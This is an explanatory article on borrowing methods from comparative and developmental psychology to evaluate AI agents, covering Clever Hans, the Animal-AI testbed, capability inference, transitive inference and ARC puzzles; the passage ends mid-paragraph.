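# Behavioural-science methods for evaluating cooperation and intelligence in artificial agents

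## How behaviour is studied and what makes a test valid

Behavioural evaluation of artificial agents uses experiments and observation to find out what computer programs can do, how they do it, and whether they cooperate with people and with each other. Nearly all of its methods are older than the programs. Psychologists and biologists who study animals or infants cannot interview their subjects, so they infer abilities from what the subjects do, and over more than a century they have learned much about how such inferences go wrong.

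An artificial agent is a program that observes a situation, acts on it and receives the consequences. Some agents learn to play a game or move around a simulated room through reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to good outcomes. Others are language models with tools. A language model learns to predict text and is then trained to follow instructions, and many now also take images as input.

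### Scores, experiments and observation

Developers mostly measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. The score is the share that a system gets right. Researchers instead use behavioural experiments to find out what produces the system's answers.

Voudouris, a cognitive scientist, illustrates the difference with a cat described by the Victorian naturalist George Romanes. The cat would jump at a door handle, hang from it by one paw, press the latch with the other and push at the doorpost with her hind legs. She would get full marks on a door-opening benchmark, but she might have understood the latch, copied people, or found the right movements by trial and error. A cat that understands latches should manage a slightly different door. A cat that copies needs somebody to copy, and one that learned by trial and error will probably fail if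 the door changes much. An experimenter therefore changes the door to help distinguish between these explanations. A control condition is a version of an experiment that removes one possible explanation to see whether the behaviour remains.

The other way to study behaviour is systematic observation, in which researchers record what subjects do without setting them a task. This is the main method of ethology, the biology of behaviour in natural surroundings, which Niko Tinbergen organised around four questions about a behaviour's mechanism, development, function and evolution. Observation alone often can't show why an animal behaves as it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of crows that drop nuts on roads, where cars crack them. The crows may have learned to use cars as nutcrackers, or they may drop nuts from a height as their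 ancestors did before there were cars. To tell which, a researcher has to compare the crows' behaviour with and without approaching cars, while allowing for the season, the time of day and the distance to the nearest nut tree. Results from controlled laboratory studies, however, may hold only for captive animals, since captive apes point and solve problems in ways that wild apes do not.

Comparative psychology, the study of behaviour and mental abilities across species, supplies most of the controlled experiments that researchers now adapt for machines. Developmental psychology adds language-free tasks designed for infants. Methods for studying cooperation come largely from behavioural economics, in which people make choices in games whose payoffs the experimenter sets, often in real money.

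### Clever Hans

*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) gives a full account of the best-known lesson in control conditions, which comes from Berlin in 1904. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching a horse named Hans, using a counting frame and food rewards. He showed Hans to the public every day, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He also spelled words using a numbered table of letters, gave the dates of weekdays and named musical notes.

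In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to settle whether von Osten was using tricks to get answers from his horse, Hans. They had good reasons to decide that he was not. Each man watched a different part of von Osten's body, and the circus manager, who knew the signals trainers use, saw none. Hans had answered other people while von Osten was away, and he also answered correctly when someone else asked the questions and von Osten stood hidden behind the questioner. The commission reported that it had found no intentional signals and no familiar kinds of unintentional ones, and it recommended further research. It expressed no opinion on whether Hans could think, although many readers took the report to say that he could.

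Some of the commission's trials did not control for what the people present knew. In these trials, one man gave Hans a number and left, then von Osten came in and told the horse to do a sum with it. Hans usually tapped the original number instead of the answer. Pfungst later suggested that the horse was responding to bystanders who still had that number in mind.

Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran the decisive experiments that October and November. He began with questions whose answers nobody present knew. If Hans got those right, von Osten's claim would stand. He alternated them with questions whose answers the questioner knew, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or stubborn horse. When Hans had to read numerals from cards that nobody else could see, he was right in 8 per cent of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, he was right in 98 per cent of 42 trials. For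 sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right when neither man knew the total, and 29 of 31 when both did.

This showed that Hans depended on the questioner, but not how. Pfungst next fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered 6 per cent of questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89 per cent when he could. An earlier series with smaller blinders shows how a partly effective control can easily mislead. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could be sure whether Hans had looked round the edge, and he answered correctly in 72 per cent of those. Anyone who counted these trials as "unseen", as von Osten did, would have concluded that sight did not matter.

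Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking for a number, a questioner leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected tap, the questioner's head jerked up, barely visibly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was making these movements. Pfungst confirmed the finding by making them on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent until 20, and got 20 taps. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst merely stooped to write a note.

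The controls showed that the horse's skill lay in reacting to movements that experienced observers had missed for months, not in arithmetic, reading or music. In his report of December 1904, Stumpf argued more broadly that if such patient teaching had brought out no trace of conceptual thought, philosophers had been right to deny it to animals, at least as far up the scale as hoofed mammals. One horse and one method of teaching are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

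### Morgan's canon and the opposite error

Over-attribution is crediting a subject with an ability it lacks. Ten years before the Berlin experiments, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against it in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. The rule, now known as Morgan's canon, is not to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. In Hans's case, the lower explanation was that he had learned to associate a movement with a carrot.

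Morgan based his canon on evolution. Higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so any given animal may have stopped short of them, and anyone who claims that an animal has a higher faculty bears the burden of proof. People often read the canon as a preference for simple explanations, but Morgan rejected that reading, pointing out that reasoning is frequently the simplest explanation of what an animal does. He also allowed explanations that appeal to a higher faculty once there is independent evidence that the animal has it, a proviso that later users tend to forget.

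The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, however, that philosophers object to Morgan's rule because "higher" and "lower" have no settled meaning, and because a standing bias towards the lower explanation is no substitute for looking at the data. Morgan's reason for expecting lower faculties to be more common also does not apply to artificial agents, because it relied on a kind of ancestry that programs do not have. Tests of these agents still need evidence that distinguishes between the higher and lower explanations.

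Under-attribution, the failure to credit an ability that the subject has, is just as much of an error. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives an example from research on dogs. Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. In one standard test, an experimenter puts a reward in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. A subject that can follow the hidden move should search behind the screen. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they could not follow it. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, so they kept track of it instead of the reward.

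Other experimenters attribute part of the difficulty to the number of steps a dog must remember. Either way, the set-up caused the failure. *What do dogs know about hidden objects?* reports that dogs search accurately for an object moved while hidden when the task is simpler, as in a version with a container at each end of a rotating beam. In *Now You See It, Now You Don’t*, Zentall and Pattison add evidence from a procedure that requires no searching, in which the experimenter shows the dogs an outcome that should surprise them.

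### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result. If a dog passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the experimenter has learned very little. Findings can be unreliable too. When 270 psychologists repeated 100 published studies, they clearly reproduced only 38 per cent of the results.

Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* traces a finding about infants over seventeen years. In 2007 researchers showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill, a second puppet that helped it up and a third that pushed it down. The infants mostly reached for the helper, which suggested that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes,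 infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first team's lead author replied in 2015 that the new puppets had not made the climber's goal clear enough. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for either puppet.

A reliable test can still be invalid. A construct is what a test is meant to measure, such as object permanence or cooperativeness, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. An arithmetic test written in long sentences has little construct validity for a child who reads poorly, because it measures reading. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts behaviour outside the test, as when pupils with high marks in an entrance examination go on to do well at the school. Ecological validity is the degree to which a test resembles the situations in which the ability is used. A memory test for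 western scrub jays has high ecological validity when the birds recover food they hid themselves, because wild jays depend on doing this.

Contamination, the presence of a test or close variants of it in a model's training data, is a threat to validity that arises with language models but not with animals or infants. Psychologists publish their test materials, often with the correct answers and explanations, and a model may have learned from all of these, so a right answer may reflect only memory. Even if the exact question is not in the training data, a model can piece together an answer from similar ones. Repeating the test will not expose the problem, because a model can give a memorised answer consistently.

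### Performance and competence

A subject's performance on a test can fall short of its competence, which is what it can do when irrelevant obstacles are removed. The classic case is Jean Piaget's hidden-object task, in which an adult covers a toy with a cloth while an infant watches. Before about nine months, infants do not search for the toy, and Piaget concluded that for them it had ceased to exist. But searching also takes memory and a coordinated series of movements, so later researchers measured where infants looked. *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds’ Search Performance* describes an experiment in which infants of three and a half months saw a box disappear behind a rotating screen and expected the box to stop the screen.

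A surprised look may not show the same understanding as a deliberate search. More generally, an experimenter who makes a task easier may end up measuring something else. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use "task demands" to mean obstacles irrelevant to the ability being tested, and argue that they complicate tests of language models in the same way as tests of children.

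A language model can fail a test partly because of how the input is formatted. Before a model receives text, software splits it into tokens, chunks that the model handles as single units, and one token can hold several digits. If the software groups digits in threes from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 999999 becomes 999 and 999. The last chunk of the first number holds only units, while the last chunk of the second holds hundreds, tens and units, so the columns do not line up for addition. If it groups them from the right, the first number becomes 1, 234 and 567, and the columns line up. Language models used to get many long sums wrong, which looked like a failure to understand numbers. Voudouris and colleagues point out that grouping from the right greatly improved the models' results, so a good part of the failure came from the format.

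Someone convinced that a subject has an ability can abuse the distinction by blaming any failure on an obstacle. In research on whether chimpanzees understand what others see, investigators attributed some negative results to poor or unnatural test designs, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a redesigned test is a better experiment or just a way to save the hypothesis. The appeal to competence is more credible when the researcher identifies the obstacle, removes it and shows that the subject then succeeds, as happened with the dogs and the tokens.

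### Artificial agents as unfamiliar subjects

Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, compares studying these models to first contact with an alien intelligence, and notes that developmental psychologists already study such aliens, namely children. Voudouris and colleagues make a similar case from animals. Tests for human adults are designed around a human body, history and ways of solving problems, so they can overestimate or underestimate the abilities of other subjects. Morgan described this problem in 1894. He imagined a chronometer with a mind that tried to work out what drives other timepieces by watching their hands. Because it had never encountered weights and a pendulum, it would assume that a kitchen clock had a mainspring like its own.

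Mitchell turned this outlook into six principles for a keynote lecture at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in the subject. A monkey that seems to be smiling is in fact terrified, and fluent conversation, the criterion in Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, may mislead in the same way.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the behaviour.
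3. Make new variations of the test items, to see whether success survives changes that ought not to matter.
4. Be curious about the mechanism. Many young children can count aloud before they know that the words stand for quantities.
5. Consider performance and competence separately.
6. Analyse the failures, and treat a negative result as a result.

Alex Taylor and colleagues, whose work on animals is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give another reason to study failures. Success on a task usually fits too many explanations, and a subject's errors, limits and biases help narrow them down. Hans's errors, for example, suggested that he was waiting for a signal to stop. In trials where nobody knew the number, he often tapped far past it, giving 14 taps for an 8 and 17 for a 10.

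A test that works for animals or children may not work for a program. The moving container is a reasonable test for a toddler but was a poor one for a dog, and an artificial agent may differ from both more than they differ from each other. Researchers who borrow a test therefore have to validate it again for each new kind of agent.

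## Animal problem-solving tasks in a virtual laboratory

Researchers can test a program on an animal experiment by rebuilding the experiment in simulation. Since 2019 they have done this with the Animal-AI Environment, a video game that reproduces the physical parts of an animal laboratory, such as walls, ramps, tunnels and food. Learning programs, language models and children can all attempt the same tasks.

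### The arena and its tasks

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a fenced square floor, 40 units by 40, and an agent one unit across that sees only what is in front of it. At each time step the agent can stay still, move forwards or backwards, turn six degrees, or move and turn at once. Green and yellow balls represent food, and touching them adds to the agent's reward. Red balls and red patches of floor represent electric shocks. Touching red floor deducts one point and ends the attempt.

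The reward starts at zero and falls by 1/t at every step, where t is the number of steps allowed. If an agent has 500 steps and reaches a ball worth 2 points on step 100, it finishes with 2 − 100/500 = 1.8 points. The falling reward takes the place of hunger in animal experiments, where experimenters often withhold food beforehand to motivate the animal. It also makes the score a crude measure, because a slow, careful agent and one that rushes about at random can both get very low scores.

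The standard set of tasks, the Animal-AI Testbed, has ten levels of 30 tasks, each with three variants that differ in details such as the agent's starting position, making 900 variants in total. In the first level, the food is in an open arena. The last level tests tool use, and the agent may have to drag food out of a red zone with a U-shaped block. Most of the task designs come from published animal experiments.

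### Following a hidden reward

Tests of object permanence show why one task is rarely enough. In a simple version, the agent cannot move at first and watches a green ball drop behind one of three walls. It then has to choose a ramp, and it cannot climb back after a wrong choice, so it cannot pass by searching behind every wall. But it can pass by heading for the spot where it last saw the ball, without understanding that the ball still exists.

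A harder version, based on an experiment with day-old chicks, removes that explanation:

1. The agent watches a ball roll away from it into a red zone.
2. The agent's view goes black. In the dark, the ball turns to one side and rolls behind a wall.
3. The lights come back on and the ball is nowhere in sight. On one side of the arena a wall could be hiding it, and on the other side nothing could.
4. An agent that works out where the ball must be goes round the wall. An agent that heads for the last place it saw the ball runs into the red zone and fails.

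An agent might still pass a task for other reasons. Perhaps training happened to reward it for going forwards a certain distance and then turning left. Mirror-image versions of the task would reveal that habit, and changing the wall colours would reveal whether the agent had learned to approach blue walls.

Controls are also needed to interpret failures, because an agent may keep track of the ball but fall off a ramp or run out of time on a roundabout route. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, therefore used a set of tasks in which many controls keep the ball in view, behind transparent walls or in holes too shallow to hide it. An agent that also fails these probably has trouble with the route. They also included 521 basic tasks on approaching food, climbing ramps and avoiding red floor, since an experimenter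 can assume that a chick wants food and can walk to it, but can't assume that a trained program will seek food or be able to reach it.

### The 2019 competition and the children

The environment's developers launched it with a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. The competition drew 61 entries, most of them neural networks trained by reinforcement learning (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022, *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*). Entrants could train their programs in the arena with every kind of object but did not see the test tasks, so no program could have learned the answers in advance. A program called Trrrrr won, and one called ironbar came second.

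The researchers then picked four tasks at random from each level and turned them into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. Fifty-nine children finished all 40 tasks. The analysis excluded 7 children and 24 programs that did badly on the four easiest tasks. It compared the remaining 52 children with 30 of the better programs. On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the programs 34 per cent.

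The table gives the results by level. The third column is the probability that a randomly chosen program outscored a randomly chosen child, where 50 per cent means no difference. The last two columns give the top programs' percentiles among the children.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Program beats child | ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch food in an open arena | 35% | 97 | 46 |
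| 2 | Choose the better of several rewards | 43% | 38 | 72 |
| 3 | Get round or over fixed obstacles | 3% | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | Avoid dangerous areas | 17% | 79 | 75 |
| 5 | Work out where unseen food must be | 13% | 33 | 48 |
| 6 | Repeat earlier tasks with changed colours and shapes | 10% | 1 | 18 |
| 7 | Repeat earlier tasks with periods of darkness | 19% | 62 | 74 |
| 8 | Find food that has gone out of sight | 5% | 25 | 0 |
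| 9 | Compare numbers of rewards | 14% | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | Use objects as tools | 25% | 32 | 21 |

The difference was not statistically significant on the first two levels. The programs did worst relative to the children on level 3, where some tasks put an obstacle in the way of food. Both top programs drove into a transparent wall and kept pushing towards the food on the other side. Level 6 changes features that should not matter. On that level, Trrrrr got round a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but failed when the agent started inside and the food was at the point. An agent with a general ability to make detours should manage both.

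Watching the programs move sometimes explained a failure better than the score did. In one task, the food had dropped into a hole, but Trrrrr circled on a large ramp. Its developers had rewarded upward movement during training, so it sought out ramps.

The 5 per cent in the table makes the results on hidden objects look clearer than they are. One of the four tasks closely resembled the chick task, with a reward that rolled out of a red zone and behind a wall. Ironbar passed it, while the average child did badly. On two tasks with several hiding places, the average child did better than ironbar. Infants have object permanence, so the children's poor result on the first task does not show that eight-year-olds lack it. A program's failure on a single task is likewise weak evidence that the program lacks it.

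The tool-use level has a similar problem. Infants of about 42 weeks can pull a string to bring an object closer, but these much older children did poorly on the virtual equivalents. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the hook was too big for players to see the whole scene at once. With no command for pulling, players also had to turn away from the food or back into the hook. The low scores on level 10 are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone understood tools.

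Testing conditions also differed between the groups. The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for their slower reactions, and could learn from one task to the next. The programs received their own speed as a number, while the children had to read it from the screen. Age made no clear difference to the children's scores, but experience with joystick games did. The gap between children and programs is too wide and consistent for these differences to explain easily, at least on levels 3, 6 and 8. However, the comparison covers only these particular programs, and the entrants did not disclose how they had trained them.

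### A newer learning algorithm

For the 2025 paper, Voudouris and colleagues used Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. It had done very well in the game Minecraft. They trained it for 25 million steps on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, adding one level at a time, and then tested it on all 900 variants.

Dreamer-v3 had thus trained on a third of the test and on tasks closely related to the rest, an advantage that no competition entrant had. Even so, it would have come 25th out of 64. A program with a few hand-written rules, which headed for any food it detected and moved forwards and to one side when stuck, would have come 27th. A program that acted at random would have come 60th, just ahead of PPO, an older learning algorithm that had the same training as Dreamer-v3.

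Dreamer-v3's odds of passing a task (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) were about 6.5 times those of random play. The odds were about 6.2 times those of random play for the hand-written program, about 22 times for the two competition leaders and 47 times for the children. Dreamer-v3 beat random play on four levels: food retrieval, preferences, changed appearances and darkness. Across all players, the odds of passing were much lower on the later levels than on level 1: 0.30 times as high for hidden objects, 0.18 times for comparing numbers and 0.37 times for tool use.

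The hand-written program did well on level 7 even though none of its rules involved remembering where anything was. That level is meant to test whether an agent keeps track of its surroundings in the dark, so passing it is weak evidence of an internal model.

Dreamer-v3's low rank may be partly due to how it was trained. The same researchers built a version of the Skinner box, in which an agent has to press a button to get food. Dreamer-v3 learned this better when it started right in front of the button and then further away in stages than when it trained only on the final task for the same total of two million steps. A different sequence of training tasks might have improved its results on the testbed too.

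### Language models in the arena

Researchers have mostly tested language models' physical understanding with questions. In one well-known benchmark, for example, the model chooses whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a rubbish bag or a tin can. In others, it sees a picture of a tower of blocks and judges whether the tower is stable, or sees a video of an object vanishing behind a screen and judges whether that could happen. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, object that such questions leave out much of the purpose of common sense, which is to notice what matters in a messy scene and act on it. The wording may also give away what the question is about.

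The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena. Each model received an image and replied with a short script, in which "Go" moved the agent a chosen distance, "Turn" rotated it, and "Think" let the model reason in words first. Each model played the same 40 tasks as the children and repeated each task three times, which gave 12 trials per level.

The models passed some tasks on levels 1 and 2 and very few on later levels. The children did better on every level, although on levels 4, 5, 9 and 10 the middle half of the children's scores overlapped with the models' scores. No model beat the ten best competition entrants on any level. In a second experiment on the first three levels, the researchers added a worked example with pictures, much like the introductory video the children had watched. The example made no consistent difference. GPT-4o improved on levels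 2 and 3, while Gemini got worse on both.

These models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The design still matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because the models played under much harder conditions than the children. The children had a continuous view and could correct their course at any moment, whereas the models received one image after each script. A model that turned all the way around in one script could therefore miss a ball right beside it. The models were also limited to 30 scripts per task, which hurt most when there were many balls to collect, and they started each task with no memory of the previous ones.

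The controls were also coarse. The models were told not to turn by less than 25 degrees and not to turn and move in the same reply. Suppose a ball is 20 units away and 12 degrees to the right. An agent going straight ahead would pass about 4 units from the ball's centre (20 × sin 12°), and the agent is only one unit wide. To face the ball, the model would have to turn 42 degrees right and then 30 degrees left, using two of its 30 scripts. Mecattaf and colleagues report that the models often lined up almost correctly, missed the ball narrowly and had to turn back.

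The experiment shows that the three models were worse than children at playing this game with these controls, but it is much weaker evidence that they understood less about objects. The drop after level 2 could mean that the models failed at physical reasoning, but the harder tasks also require more steering, and each level had only four different tasks. Matched tasks like those Burden and colleagues used, some with the ball in view and some with it hidden, would help to separate problems with reasoning from problems with steering. Having children play with the same commands and still images would be another check. Mecattaf and colleagues themselves propose letting the models act at every time step, or first training them on simple navigation.

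### Estimating abilities from passes and failures

All these tasks require several abilities, so a researcher cannot tell from a total score which one an agent lacks. Burden and colleagues describe each task by its features, such as how far away the food is, and write a formula for how those features and the agent's abilities together determine the chance of a pass. They then use Bayesian inference to estimate which abilities would best explain the agent's passes and failures. They call this triangulation.

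Their formula for simple food-fetching tasks uses two abilities, navigation and vision. Leaving out random noise, any preference for left or right, and food that is not straight ahead, it is:

chance of a pass = σ(navigation − distance) × σ(vision − smallness)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. That probability is 0.5 when ability equals demand and approaches 1 as ability rises further above demand. Smallness runs from 0 for the largest food to 1.9 for the smallest. The formula multiplies the two parts because good eyesight cannot make up for an inability to move, or the reverse.

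Suppose that an agent is one of two types, each equally likely at the start. A "mover" has navigation 5 and vision 0, and a "spotter" has navigation 1 and vision 1.8. It gets two tasks, one with large food 3 units away (smallness 0) and one with tiny food 1 unit away (smallness 1.8). For the mover, the chance of passing the first is σ(2) × σ(0) = 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. The other chances follow in the same way:

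| | Far, large food | Near, tiny food |
|---|---|---|
| Mover | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Spotter | 0.10 | 0.25 |

If the agent passes the first task and fails the second, the probability of that pattern is 0.44 × 0.86 = 0.38 for a mover and 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.08 for a spotter, so the agent is about 83 per cent likely to be a mover. If it fails the first and passes the second, it is about 74 per cent likely to be a spotter. Its score is one out of two in both cases. The real method considers every possible combination of abilities instead of two types, and uses many more tasks.

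The method distinguished between some programs with the same score when applied to 68 competition entrants on 69 simple tasks. UniboTeam and CHROMA both passed 78 per cent of the tasks, but their estimated navigation abilities were 2.9 and 3.8 on a scale up to 5.3, with a margin of about 0.7 either way. For programs that passed between 20 and 70 per cent of the tasks, the profiles also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the average score did. This is some evidence of predictive validity, although the unseen tasks were of the same kind.

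Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition entrants, so for a stricter test the researchers split into two teams. One team invented 30 simulated agents with known strengths and weaknesses and generated their results on 2,188 object-permanence tasks. The other team tried to infer the agents' profiles from the results, without knowing how the agents were designed. It described about three quarters of the agents correctly, and was especially good at spotting those that understood hidden objects but had one specific weakness, such as difficulty with ramps.

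The method wrongly gave top marks for object permanence to two agents that always went to where they had last seen the reward. These agents passed 99 and 94 per cent of the tasks. Only the chick task could show that they lacked object permanence, and only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were hidden-reward tasks of that type, so an agent could fail all 36 and still pass over 98 per cent. Burden and colleagues suggest giving those tasks extra weight when an agent does well on everything else.

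The method also depends on researchers listing the right features. One simulated agent could follow hidden objects reliably only in the version with three hiding places. The second team's formula did not include the type of task, so the agent's other failures were attributed to poor object permanence and trouble with raised platforms.

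## Reasoning tests that separate a rule from a shortcut

Some simulated agents passed nearly every hidden-object task by always going to the last place they had seen the reward. Reasoning tests have the same weakness, because a subject can often reach the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades in transitive inference, a task they give to animals. It has come up again in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles designed for machines.

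### Transitive inference

Transitive inference means working out how two things are related from how each is related to a third. For example, if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. To test it in a pigeon, an experimenter puts five pictures in a secret order, A to E. On each training trial, the pigeon sees two neighbouring pictures and gets food for pecking the higher one, so it learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then shows it B and D together for the first time. If the pigeon has worked out the order, it should choose B.

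The test needs five pictures because the first, A, always brings food and the last never does. With four pictures, every new pair contains one of these end pictures, so a pigeon could pass by choosing A and avoiding D. With five, the new pair B and D contains neither end picture, and B and D each bring food in one of their two training pairs.

Most species pass tests of transitive inference, according to Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*, written by a researcher who works with pigeons. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) cites studies of monkeys, rats, fish and paper wasps, and one of a simple neural network that made transitive choices. That range of subjects is a reason to look for a simple explanation.

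Here is one. Suppose the animal gives each picture a value equal to the share of trials on which it was the right choice. That is 1 for A, 0.5 for B, C and D, and 0 for E. Suppose also that a fifth of the right picture's value rubs off on the wrong picture beside it. Then:

- A = 1
- B = 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70
- C = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.64
- D = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.63
- E = 0 + 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.13

An animal that picks the picture with the higher value gets every training pair right and also chooses B over D, without knowing that the pictures form a series. Psychologists call this value transfer.

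A different learning rule works even better. Every picture starts with a value of 0. After each trial, the correct picture's value rises and the wrong one's falls by the same amount, until the correct one leads by 1. The values settle at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, so B ends 2 above D.

### Telling the explanations apart

Across species, subjects do better on pairs that include an end item. They also do better when the two items are further apart in the series (the symbolic distance effect). The distance effect is evidence against step-by-step reasoning, because a subject that recalled "B over C", then "C over D", and so on would need more steps for distant pairs and should find them harder.

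Better performance on distant pairs does not count against the simple learning rules. Under the second rule, A and B end up 1 apart and A and E end up 4 apart, so distant pairs should be easier. A mental line would have the same effect, because neighbours on it are easy to confuse. Drake University's *relational learning*, a page about research on pigeons and other animals, describes evidence that animals may arrange the items along such a line.

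Changing the training is more informative. Suppose the animal has had 100 trials with each pair, and the experimenter adds 300 more trials of D with E. D has now been the right choice in 400 of its 500 trials, so its own value rises to 0.8, above B's 0.70. An animal that relies on value transfer should switch to D, while one that knows the order should stay with B. But an animal using the second learning rule would also stay with B, because the extra trials have no effect once D leads E by 1.

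A test with linked lists detects both rules. The experimenter trains a second list, F to J, in the same way, and then teaches the animal only that E beats F. In the combined order, D ranks above G. But D was second from last in its own list and G was second in its own, so value transfer gives G 0.70 and D 0.63, and the second rule gives G 1 and D −1. Training on E and F does not change these values. Both rules therefore predict that the animal will choose G, and only an animal that has joined the lists should choose D.

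Animals of the same species may differ in whether they use a rule or a shortcut. The Drake researchers found that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, impaired the choices only of pigeons that were not relying on reward values. The pigeons had been reaching the same correct answers by different means, a difference that a species-wide conclusion about whether pigeons reason would have hidden.

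Researchers have refined the simple accounts on the five-item task, and Allen (2006) questions how well they extend to something like a primate social hierarchy, which may contain scores of individuals. By contrast, Phillips (2022), in *Transitive inference in non-humans?*, urges caution about crediting so many species with transitive inference.

### The same test for language models

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used transitive inference as a case study in testing language models. They object to evaluations that yield a single score, and report that methods from animal research gave a richer picture of what the models could do. Mitchell's list, given earlier, draws on their five principles and includes most of them. One it omits is keeping claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism.

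The principles draw on animal experiments. In one that *Position* describes, chimpanzees saw a sample picture and, after a short delay, had to pick the matching one. They were right over 90 per cent of the time, but control conditions showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose when, rather than learning to match. In another, pigeons doing a matching task memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule when there were up to 768. A small set of test items can therefore lead testers to underestimate a subject's ability to learn a rule.

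Language models need different controls from pigeons. A pigeon learns the pairs over many trials, whereas a model can receive them all in one prompt, so the reward histories worked out above don't apply, but other shortcuts do. *How do we generalize?* (2021) illustrates transitive inference with the prices of pineapples, kiwifruit and oranges. A model may have learned from its training data that pineapples cost more than oranges, and could then answer correctly without making the inference. Made-up names rule out this shortcut, and shuffling the order of the statements controls for a tendency to choose whichever item comes first.

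Experimenters also usually explain to human participants what the test trials require, which they cannot do for animals. A model that gets the explanation is taking the human version of the test, so its score should not be compared with an animal's.

Rane and colleagues also borrow a convention from biology for reporting results. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, and do so less often as the pups grow. Biologists can call this "functional" teaching without claiming that the adults know what the pups know. Similarly, researchers could say that a model that passes well-controlled tests has functional transitive inference without claiming to know the mechanism. Rane and colleagues argue that such methods are worth trying on language models, which some people think are too unlike any animal, because the methods already work on very diverse animals. They concede that the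 results may be less interesting than they expect.

### Grid puzzles and core knowledge

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test whether a program can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one simple puzzle of this kind, each input contains several coloured shapes, and the output is the same grid with the top and bottom shapes removed.

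The puzzles rely only on what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her collaborators call core knowledge. This includes the idea that the world is made of objects that persist and move as wholes, a sense of small quantities, and basic geometry such as symmetry and containment. Chollet treats these concepts as innate. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* notes that this is controversial, since children might learn them, but that people clearly have them either way. Limiting the puzzles to these concepts is meant to make the comparison between people and machines fair, because neither benefits from schooling or general knowledge.

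Machines did poorly on ARC for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 88 per cent at its high-compute setting. The average person scores 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set of puzzles.

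Nearly all such results come from tests given as text. The tester replaces each colour with a digit (black is 0, blue is 1 and so on) and gives the model rows of digits. The digits are meant to be arbitrary labels, but a model can use the fact that 8 is larger than 3, information that a person looking at cyan and green doesn't have.

### Right grids and wrong rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined how models were getting the right answers. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and three test grids per puzzle, making 480 test grids in all. Three models were asked for both the output grid and the rule in words. The researchers sorted the rules into those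 that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. They then compared the models' rules with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

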